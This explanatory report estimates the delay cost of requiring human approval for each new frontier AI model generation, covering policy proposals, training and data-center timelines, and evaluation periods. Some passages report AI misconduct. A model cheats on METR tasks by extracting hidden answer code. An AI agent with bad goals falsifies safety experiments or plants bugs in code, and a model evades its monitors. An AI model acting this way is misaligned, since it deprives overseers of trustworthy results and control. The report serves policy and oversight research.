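# The delay cost of requiring human approval once per frontier model generation

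## What would approval once per model generation require?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A model generation is a new model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor, usually built on a new large training run, though people in the field disagree about where one generation ends and the next begins.

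Training has two main stages. The first and usually larger stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict data, much of it text, and acquires most of its general knowledge. Post-training then makes the pretrained model usable. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. The successor run is the large training run that will produce the next model generation.

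Developers increasingly use their current models to help build the next ones. When AI models build better AI models, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), treats self-improvement as a spectrum, in a passage that Eli Lifland quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). At one end are chores that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end is a model that builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, after which the successor does the same. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able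 to soon.

Generation-level sign-off is one of several proposals to put a human decision somewhere in this loop. It requires named people to approve each new generation before the developer may train it or use it, but not each experiment or code change. Supporters base their case on comparing two durations. The generation interval T is the time from one generation to the next with no approval rule in force. The review time A is the time from a complete submission to a decision. T runs to months and A to weeks, so supporters conclude that the review adds little delay.

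That conclusion also depends on the slack, S, which is the time after the review begins during which the successor run could not have started anyway, perhaps because its computers were not ready. The net delay, D, is A minus S, or zero if S is larger. A four-week review adds no delay if the hardware is five weeks away, and four weeks if everything is ready. The delay therefore depends on when the approval falls in the schedule, which the scientists who first wrote the rule down did not specify.

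### Where the rule comes from

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from several countries to discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) lists five things that no AI system should do. The first item is that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement adds that this covers new AI systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. A new generation by definition has greater ability, so the rule applies to it once AI does enough of the building.

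The 2024 red line requires both human approval and human assistance, and sign-off provides only approval. Suppose AI agents design, run and test the successor, and a committee reads the results and signs. People have then approved the successor but hardly assisted, so it is at best arguable that the process respects the red line.

IDAIS also asked governments to register training runs above certain thresholds, and said developers should have to show convincingly that they would not cross the lines. The scientists did not settle who would give approval, how often, or at what stage.

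A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". They reported that 20 participants in a two-day workshop, drawn from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, had agreed on two thresholds, with two recommendations for each.

The first threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. A company has reached it if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The group held that, by then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train their systems, test them and establish that they are safe. Developers should also have tools to catch AI agents misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised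 training run.

The second, more extreme threshold is reached when AI agents can attain catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, say), using less than a hundred times the computation frontier developers use for training and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, developers should be rapidly disclosing new catastrophic risks to their home governments and should have security strong enough to stop the theft of their critical software. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds communication tools, and neither is binding.

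Although the paper starts from a rule about approval, none of its four recommendations is an approval step. Two of them do describe what a meaningful approval would need. A reviewer must understand how the developer trained and tested the model to know what they are approving. The company must also be able to detect training runs for which nobody asked permission, because otherwise approving a single run achieves little. The paper also advises developers not to rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems, which limits how far a company could shorten the review time A by giving the review to a model.

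In 2026 the demand shifted from scientists to company staff and politicians. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. Neither text specifies a number of days or a stage of development. The proposals of November and December do, and they differ mostly in the stage at which they would require approval.

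### A gate before the successor run

A developer could need approval to begin pretraining the next generation. Requiring approval at this point affects the schedule more directly than requiring it at any other. If the data, code and computers are ready, each day of review delays the start of the run by a day. If they aren't ready, the review may cause no delay.

Reviewers who decide before training begins have no new model to examine. They must guess at its risks from the training plan, the company's security, and the current generation's behavior. The advantage is that they can refuse before a dangerous model exists.

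While the run waits, staff and existing models keep finding better training methods that it can use when it starts, so the developer recovers some of the lost time. Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled a single six-week postponement of pretraining like the one Anthropic announced in November. He found that it delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. His estimate does not carry over to an approval requirement that delayed every successor run by six weeks.

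In Amodei's outline for a federal law, companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model, and the government could block the training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) could also restrict training, but through general limits. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of this bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a clause under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development.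 A bound on inputs could cap the computing power used in a training run, but a company that stayed within the bounds would not need permission for each run.

### A gate before use in research

The second position comes after training. People can test the model, but the developer may not yet use it to improve later models. This gate therefore delays the new model's contribution to its successors.

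While a new model awaits approval, work on the next generation continues with the best model already in use. Dewi Gould and Bostock (2026) argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is modest because this older model is only slightly behind. For a single generation, if research runs g times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days loses about W × (1 − 1/g) days of progress. A 60-day wait therefore loses 10 days if the new model speeds research up by a fifth, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The same wait causes a longer delay as models get better at research, which is also when the rule's supporters most want it.

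This gate has attracted the most specific proposals. Amodei wants a law to impose a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. On this wording, the developer could still sell the model during the wait or use it for safety research that does not raise capabilities. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

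Anthropic has begun a shorter version of the proposal on its own. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and that the period may grow. Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the period he recommends for the law. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), interpreted the gap as a sign of the pressure AI companies face from investors and rivals. The trial covers any model that advances the frontier, whereas the law would cover only those with significantly greater capabilities.

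Opinions of the 14-day wait vary. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 50. After reading the new essay, he corrected the 50 to 85. Lifland also wants much more, but he calls the trial "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. He estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. His estimate for the six-week pretraining delay is two to three days. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because only the wait recurs with each new model, but they show that one can infer little about a delay's effect from its length without knowing which activity stops.

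The SAFE AI Act draft also has a gate at this stage. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal deployment, when a company starts using them for its own work, and again before external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft leaves CAISI to define "meaningful". Testing before internal deployment would be a considerable change. As of April 2025, according to Clymer and colleagues, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no mechanism for tracking the ones that companies used internally.

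### A gate before public release

The third position is the most familiar, because it resembles the licensing of a medicine. The developer has finished the model but may not release it to the public until someone approves it. This delays revenue and customers' access, but it need not delay the next generation, because the developer can keep using the unreleased model internally, including for research on its successor. A release review could last three months without delaying the start of the successor's training run, unless the company needed the revenue to pay for that run.

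For the same reason, a release gate does little about recursive self-improvement. The loop that worried the scientists in 2024 runs inside the company. A release gate is still worth having because it protects the public from misuse of the model and from its failures in ordinary use.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval once per model generation. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verification organisations would help evaluate it. They add that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic has paused the general release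 of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve.

Two other bills are weaker. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also give the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The part of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act that deals with self-improvement has no approval requirement. It directs CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors, which might help a future reviewer judge when an approval requirement had become necessary.

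### Clocks and decisions

A waiting period ends on a known date whether or not anyone has looked at the model. Under Anthropic's trial, as worded, a new model becomes available for capability research on the fifteenth day even if the tests have gone badly, unless another rule prevents it. Approval instead requires a decision by people, who can refuse, attach conditions, or decide late.

The difference matters a good deal for the delay cost. A developer can plan around a fixed waiting period because it knows the length in advance and can arrange other work to fill it. With an approval, the developer must allow for the review time A and the chance of a refusal, after which it must fix the problems and submit again. The claim that reviews take weeks covers only A, not the work of preparing the first submission or any second submission.

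Waiting periods are predictable because they end without anyone having to approve the model. In September Amodei described pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. A waiting period provides the time, but confirmation requires someone who can refuse. Amodei's legal outline provides for that separately by letting the government block training, internal deployment or release, subject to "a well-defined administrative process". Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process will keep contested judgement calls out of it, given how immature the science of risk assessment is. The outline's waiting period is not entirely fixed either, because an agency that can extend it repeatedly has something close to a veto.

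Requiring approval also differs from giving the government a power to block, because a developer who hears nothing from the official must wait under the first but may proceed under the second. Amodei's outline would give the government a power to block. So would the SAFE AI Act draft, which, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, gives that power to the Commerce Secretary, although models would also have to meet government standards. Most of that draft would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately.

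The MONITOR Act is therefore the only one of these proposals that clearly requires outside approval before a company can proceed. That approval comes at release, when a review is least likely to delay the next model. The 2024 red line was about building more capable systems, so honouring it would require approval at one of the earlier gates, from people with the authority to refuse.

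## How long do pretraining, post-training and cluster construction take?

Approval at an early gate delays a developer only if it was otherwise ready to go on. That depends on how long each stage of a generation takes and which stages overlap. These durations are hard to find. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that developers usually keep even the amount of computation behind a model secret for competitive reasons. The best-documented frontier model is still GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. For models from 2025 and 2026, outsiders mostly have to infer durations from the amount of computation and the size of the cluster.

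A model generation goes through small experiments, data preparation, pretraining, post-training, safety testing, internal use and public release. These stages overlap, so the order is only approximate. Staff choose data for the next model while colleagues are still post-training the current one, and testing starts well before post-training ends. The lengths of the stages therefore add up to more than the generation interval T.

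### Experiments and data preparation

Before a developer gives a large cluster to one run for months, its researchers train many small models. They vary the design, size and data, then fit curves, known as scaling laws, that relate those choices to the result. They use these curves to plan the large run. The result is usually pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Meanwhile, other staff collect and filter text and prepare tasks for the later reinforcement learning.

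There is no good public figure for the length of either activity, and it isn't obvious what such a figure would measure. Frontier developers run experiments continuously, and preparation for a particular model ends only when someone decides the recipe is good enough to justify using the big cluster. Twelve weeks seems a fair allowance for the work specific to one model, but that is a guess. Its accuracy matters less because most of this work happens during the later stages of the previous generation.

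### Pretraining

GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Meta's 2024 model, Llama 3, took up to about 90 days.

Epoch AI, the research institute where Lee's analysis appeared, has also estimated how run length changes over time. From its database of notable AI models, it selected the language models that were among the five largest by training computation when published. It then dropped models published before 2020 and those with no estimate of training time, which left 38. Epoch regressed the logarithm of training time on publication date, which assumes that run length grows by a constant percentage each year. It estimated that run length increases by a factor of about 1.4 each year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which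 means refitting the line many times on random resamples of the same models.

The confidence interval is narrow, but it covers only the scatter among those 38 models, not the possibility that models with a known training time differ from the others. That is a real concern because developers have become more secretive. The interval also does not show that the growth will continue, and Epoch expects it to stop because runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that limit in May 2027. Following the trend back from that date gives a training time of about seven and a half months, or 32 weeks, for a frontier model published in December 2026.

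Anthropic's disclosures about its 2026 models do not fit a figure like that very well. On 4 December, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used far fewer. The forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 is about five times as many. The largest clusters have grown by much more than a factor of five since 2022, so a developer would have little reason to spend seven months on a computation of that size.

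Part of the explanation may be that Epoch selected its models by size. The most capable models of 2026 are not necessarily the largest, and McCandlish argued that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. (He concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25.) McCandlish also said only "most", and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting him.

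Epoch's trend therefore describes the largest runs up to about 2025 reasonably well, but it is a weak guide to a typical frontier model now. Calculating the training time from the hardware is more useful.

### Run length is a choice

The time a run takes is the number of operations divided by the speed of the cluster:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

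Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. They convert other chips into "H100 equivalents" by comparing peak speeds. The table below assumes a utilisation of 40% and shows how long 10^26 operations, McCandlish's ceiling for most Claude models, would take on clusters of different sizes.

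| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's guess for training Claude Opus 4 models | 25,000 | 116 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 29 |
| New Carlisle, June 2025 | 300,000 | 10 |
| New Carlisle, October 2026 | 818,000 | 3.5 |

Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites gives the capacities of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, and of the New Carlisle site in Indiana in 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the latest capacity. The days are inferences.

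Lee made a similar calculation from Epoch's estimates of GPT-4's training compute, its training time and data center capacity, again at 16-bit precision. He found that, as of December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or around 70 in the time GPT-4's took. He expected Colossus 2, also in Memphis, to more than double those numbers by the end of 2026, and Fairwater Wisconsin to complete over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

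Lee counted runs done in parallel, which doesn't show that a whole site could train a single GPT-4 in a day and a third. The chips in a run must keep exchanging results, so adding more chips eventually helps less and less. Developers also don't routinely give a whole site to one run, since data centers may also host experiments and serve customers (Epoch AI). The last two rows of the table are therefore lower limits, and actual runs may take much longer.

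A developer with a faster cluster can either finish the same run sooner or keep the run at three months and use more computation. Developers have mostly done the latter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, through both more chips and better ones. Epoch AI's more recent list shows the record for a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024. If developers had kept the computation fixed and always used the same share of the record site, their runs would have halved in length every seven months. Instead, the largest runs got longer until at least 2025. Epoch AI estimates that extra training time contributed about a third of the total growth in training scale since 2018.

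If Nesov's guess of 25,000 H100s is right, a Claude model just under the 10^26 ceiling took a little under four months to train, and one that used half as much compute took about two. He had guessed 50,000 before McCandlish's statement, so the figure is uncertain. GPT-4's training time also falls between two and four months.

Anthropic's next run may be much larger. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company postponed it from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Nesov expects the run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. By the formula above, that would take seven to eight weeks on all of New Carlisle as it stood in October, or about 15 weeks on half of it. People outside the company don't know the size of the run or the share of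 the site it will use, so we can conclude only that a run of roughly three months is feasible on existing hardware.

Pretraining may also no longer have a clear end. Nesov thinks, based on the loss figures, that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on more data. He guesses, for instance, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 trained for longer. If so, one long run can yield several products, and an approval rule tied to the start of pretraining would have to specify whether resuming a run counts as starting one.

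### From pretrained model to release

Developers do not usually announce when post-training starts or finishes. Outsiders can sometimes establish how much time passed between the end of pretraining and release, but that period also includes safety testing, product work and any time the finished model spent waiting for release.

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a long gap of about seven months, or 30 weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more recent, but its gap is less clear. Around January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released a first version in June 2024 and a revised one in October, so the gap was two to five months if he meant the first version and six to nine if he meant the second. He also didn't specify whether "training" included post-training. The general evidence is hardly more precise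 than Epoch AI's observation, in a study of how long chips stay in use, that the public announcement often comes weeks or months after training ends.

Post-training can also produce much of a new generation's improvement by itself. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

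The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Even if the curve is flat, OpenAI may have pretrained new models during those years. It changed its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units for the model, and a developer would normally pretrain a new model after such a change. So OpenAI probably did new pretraining runs, but they did little to lower the loss.

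That period seems to be over. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But the earlier years show that a developer can make large gains without a better pretrained model. When it builds on one it already has, it skips about 13 weeks of pretraining and needs time only for the later stages. Post-training for a full generation plausibly takes eight weeks. That fits within the known gaps between pretraining and release, but nobody outside the companies has measured it.

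Safety testing overlaps with post-training. Testers can look for dangerous knowledge or hacking ability in an early version, but they have to repeat some tests on the final one, because late training can change how a model behaves. The gaps above are consistent with two or three weeks of testing after the last significant change, though this too is an inference and covers only the developer's own tests.

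Internal use can begin once the model is good enough to be helpful, possibly before the final tests finish. Anthropic's 14-day wait falls at the start of this stage. The best evidence on how long the stage lasts comes from the charts in Kaplan's article, which include three internal models dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released none of them by 5 December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

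The August model had therefore gone unreleased for between 14 and 18 weeks, depending on the day in August. This is the most recent duration available for any of the late stages, but the reason for the wait is uncertain. If the August date marks the end of pretraining, part of that time went on post-training. Anthropic may never have meant to sell this version. Its pause on general releases may also account for some of the wait, which would then be shorter without the pause. The dates do show that a developer can hold a model unreleased for more than three months while continuing to produce stronger ones.

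### Building the cluster

The fastest well-known construction project is Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's xAI. A presentation by the investment firm BOND, using xAI's figures, gives 122 days from the start of work on the site to completion. xAI had been told to expect 24 months. It installed the computers in a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to construct a new building. The 122 days also covered only part of the eventual cluster. In Epoch's list, the site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and reached 200,000 the following February.

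Starting from empty land takes much longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large American sites and found that the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, and some of the others were also forecasts when Epoch published them.

Individual sites show where the time goes:

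- At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI, the developer Crusoe finished the first building shell six months after clearing the land, according to the data company Cleanview.
- At a sister site in New Mexico, construction began in September 2025. Seven months later the builders were still working on foundations. Epoch estimates that they will complete the campus in the last quarter of 2028, more than three years after they began.
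- Meta took between two and three years to build the first five buildings at New Albany, Ohio. It then put up five large tents to house more chips and expected to complete them within a year (*These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*).

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months as the time to build an ordinary data center's shell in most American markets, and cites a national average wait of four years for power. Large AI sites have often gotten power sooner than that, but a building can still be finished before it has the power to run a cluster.

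All these dates are less certain than they look. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. Where it has no direct sign that a building is running, it assumes that fitting out takes 150 days from the completion of the roof, or longer if cooling or power is visibly missing. Some companies call a site "operational" on the first day it draws power, and others on the day the computers come online. Epoch infers power from its estimates of cooling capacity, which could be too high or too low by a factor of two, although they were almost exactly right in the two cases it could check.

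Forecast completion dates also change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027. A year later, Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* gave 2028. Some planned capacity is never built. OpenAI, for example, has pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene (Epoch AI).

Construction does not add its full one to three years to each generation, because developers build new clusters while they train on existing ones, and they use a finished cluster for several models. New Carlisle is an example of both, and training in its first building did not have to wait for the last to be finished. The site had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025 and 818,000 in October 2026, and Epoch projects 1,746,000 for early 2028. At one point between those dates, when the site already had 686,000 H100 equivalents,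 Epoch's satellite view showed two newly roofed buildings and bare land reserved for 14 more (Epoch AI).

The chips also stay useful for longer than one model generation. For the five most recent chip designs that had dropped out of frontier training, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Modern designs each trained an average of 9.3 frontier models, but that count covers all developers, so it doesn't show how many generations one cluster will serve. A cluster can also be reused by another developer. xAI built Colossus 1 for itself, and Epoch now lists Anthropic as its user.

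Construction affects a training run's start date only if the run is too large for the developer's existing machines. In that case, the run can't start until the new buildings are finished.

### One generation in weeks

The timeline below is for a developer that already has its cluster and trains a new model from scratch. Pretraining starts at week 0.

| Stage | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and data preparation | −12 to 0 | Inferred; an allowance |
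| Pretraining | 0 to 13 | Measured for GPT-4; inferred for a current model |
| Post-training | 13 to 21 | Inferred |
| Safety testing of near-final and final versions | 20 to 23 | Inferred |
| Internal use for ordinary work | from 21 | Inferred |
| Internal use for building later models | from 23 | 14-day wait is Anthropic's stated policy; starting week inferred |
| Public release | about 35 | Inferred; assumes 14 weeks of internal use, the low end for Anthropic's August model |

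"Measured" is slightly too strong even for GPT-4, since the 90 to 100 days are an estimate in Epoch's database. The table omits the cluster because several model generations use it. Construction of a gigawatt site would have begun at least 52 and perhaps 187 weeks (1 to 3.6 years) before the site reached that capacity.

Pretraining could plausibly take as little as 8 weeks, if Anthropic used all of New Carlisle for a run of the size Nesov expects, or as long as 32 weeks if it follows Epoch's trend. Release would move to about week 43 if the developer took as long after pretraining as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The 8-week estimate for post-training is the least certain. A developer that uses more of its compute for reinforcement learning could easily need twice as long, and a small update could need much less time.

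The length of a generation can mean either the time from the start of pretraining to public release or the time between the starts of successive pretraining runs. In the table, the first is about 35 weeks. The second could in principle be 13 weeks, because the cluster is free for another large run from week 13 if post-training and customers do not need the same chips, and the developer could begin that run if its recipe were ready. A four-week review is about a ninth of 35 weeks and nearly a third of 13. When runs overlap in this way, T is closer to 13 weeks than to 35.

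## How long would a review board take?

No outside board has ever had to approve a successor run, so nobody has measured how long approval takes. The closest evidence comes from tests of finished models before release, and from two occasions in 2026 when the US government held a model back. Medicine and biology have much longer records of review, though their boards examine different things.

### What the board would examine

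With no new model to test yet, the board would have to judge the plan for the training run, the company's current model, and the company itself.

The training plan would cover the size of the run, its data, its reinforcement learning tasks, and which parts of the work the developer has handed to existing models. The plan would be least helpful for checking the work done by those models. Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI agent with bad goals could plant dangerous knowledge in the training data it generates, falsify the results of safety experiments, or put bugs in code. A plan can look sound even if any of this is happening, so the board would also want the developer's monitoring records.

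Tests of the current model are the best available indication of what its successor might do. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Those tests are meant for deployment decisions, but a board deciding on a training run would want them too, plus an estimate of how much more capable the next model will be.

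The board would also need evidence of how secure the model weights are. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The usual evidence is a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Lastly, the board would have to find out how much of the development work people at the company understand.

Gathering this evidence takes much longer than deciding on it, but only part of that time counts towards the review time A. If the developer submits finished test reports, the board only has to read them, ask questions and vote, which might take days. If the board commissions its own tests after receiving the submission, A also includes the time those tests take. A statement that reviews take weeks could refer to either arrangement.

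### How long outside testers get

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published figures up to spring 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The table lists the cases since September 2024 for which a source states how long an independent evaluator had. METR is a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body.

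| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
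| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median access period is one week. This is only weak evidence that reviews are short, because the developer set the period by giving evaluators access when a version was ready and releasing the model on a date it chose. The table therefore shows how long companies were willing to let outsiders examine their models. None of these evaluators had the power to stop a release.

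Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Under an approval rule, a reviewer in Apollo's position would have had to ask for more time or decide without the evidence.

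Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious flaws. They can run existing tests and try simple attacks, but they usually can't design new methods, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that failed. Only GPT-5 and, by METR's count, o3 and o4-mini got as much as three weeks.

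The model may also change so much in four weeks that the version the evaluators tested differs from the one the company releases. This would matter less for a decision on a successor's training run, since the current model is already finished.

Deeper access tends to lengthen a review because evaluators typically need more time to make use of it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators send prompts and read the answers, from white-box access, where they can examine and alter the model's internal workings. They suggest white-box access for models with a step change in capabilities, or where a deployment decision depends on the result. A new generation that needs sign-off would often meet both conditions.

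Extra time doesn't settle every question. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code containing an expected answer. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure. Counting it as success raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

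METR considered none of these numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. That judgement is reasonable, but a board with a legal duty to approve or refuse might have been uncomfortable relying on it. METR also pointed out that a model might learn to evade its monitors, and that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which tests before deployment don't provide.

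Evaluators can also lose early access to models. In September 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the institute got no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models.

### How long decisions have taken

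There are far fewer figures on how long decisions take than on how long tests take. The two cases with the best-documented dates are from the summer of 2026, and both concern access to finished models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the order 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). During those 18 days Anthropic also added safeguards against a hacking risk that researchers at Amazon had found, so the total includes repair and negotiation as well as review, and the published dates don't show how long each took.

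OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI did further testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration gave its go-ahead by 7 July, 11 days after the limited launch, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. The whole review took longer than 11 days, because OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before 26 June.

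A White House official denied that this was an approval, telling Axios that companies decide when to release their models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, thinks the program is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This dispute matters less for estimating how long a review would take than the effort involved. In both cases, senior officials and a company desperate to release its product gave the process their attention. A routine review might get less attention from both.

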